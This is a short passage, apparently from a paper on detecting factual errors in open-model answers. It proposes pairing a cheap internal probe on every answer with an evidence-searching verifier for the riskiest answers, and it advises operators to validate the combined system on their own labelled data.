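An operator who hosts an open model can run a probe on every answer with little extra computation. They can then send the riskiest answers to a verifier that searches for evidence, and average the two scores for those answers. In UniFact, errors overlapped least when an internal signal was paired with outside evidence in this way. For mathematics, Tong and colleagues' results suggest using sampled answers as the second check. The experiments in this section test these parts separately, not the whole arrangement,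 so the operator should compare the full system with the probe alone on their own labelled answers, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.
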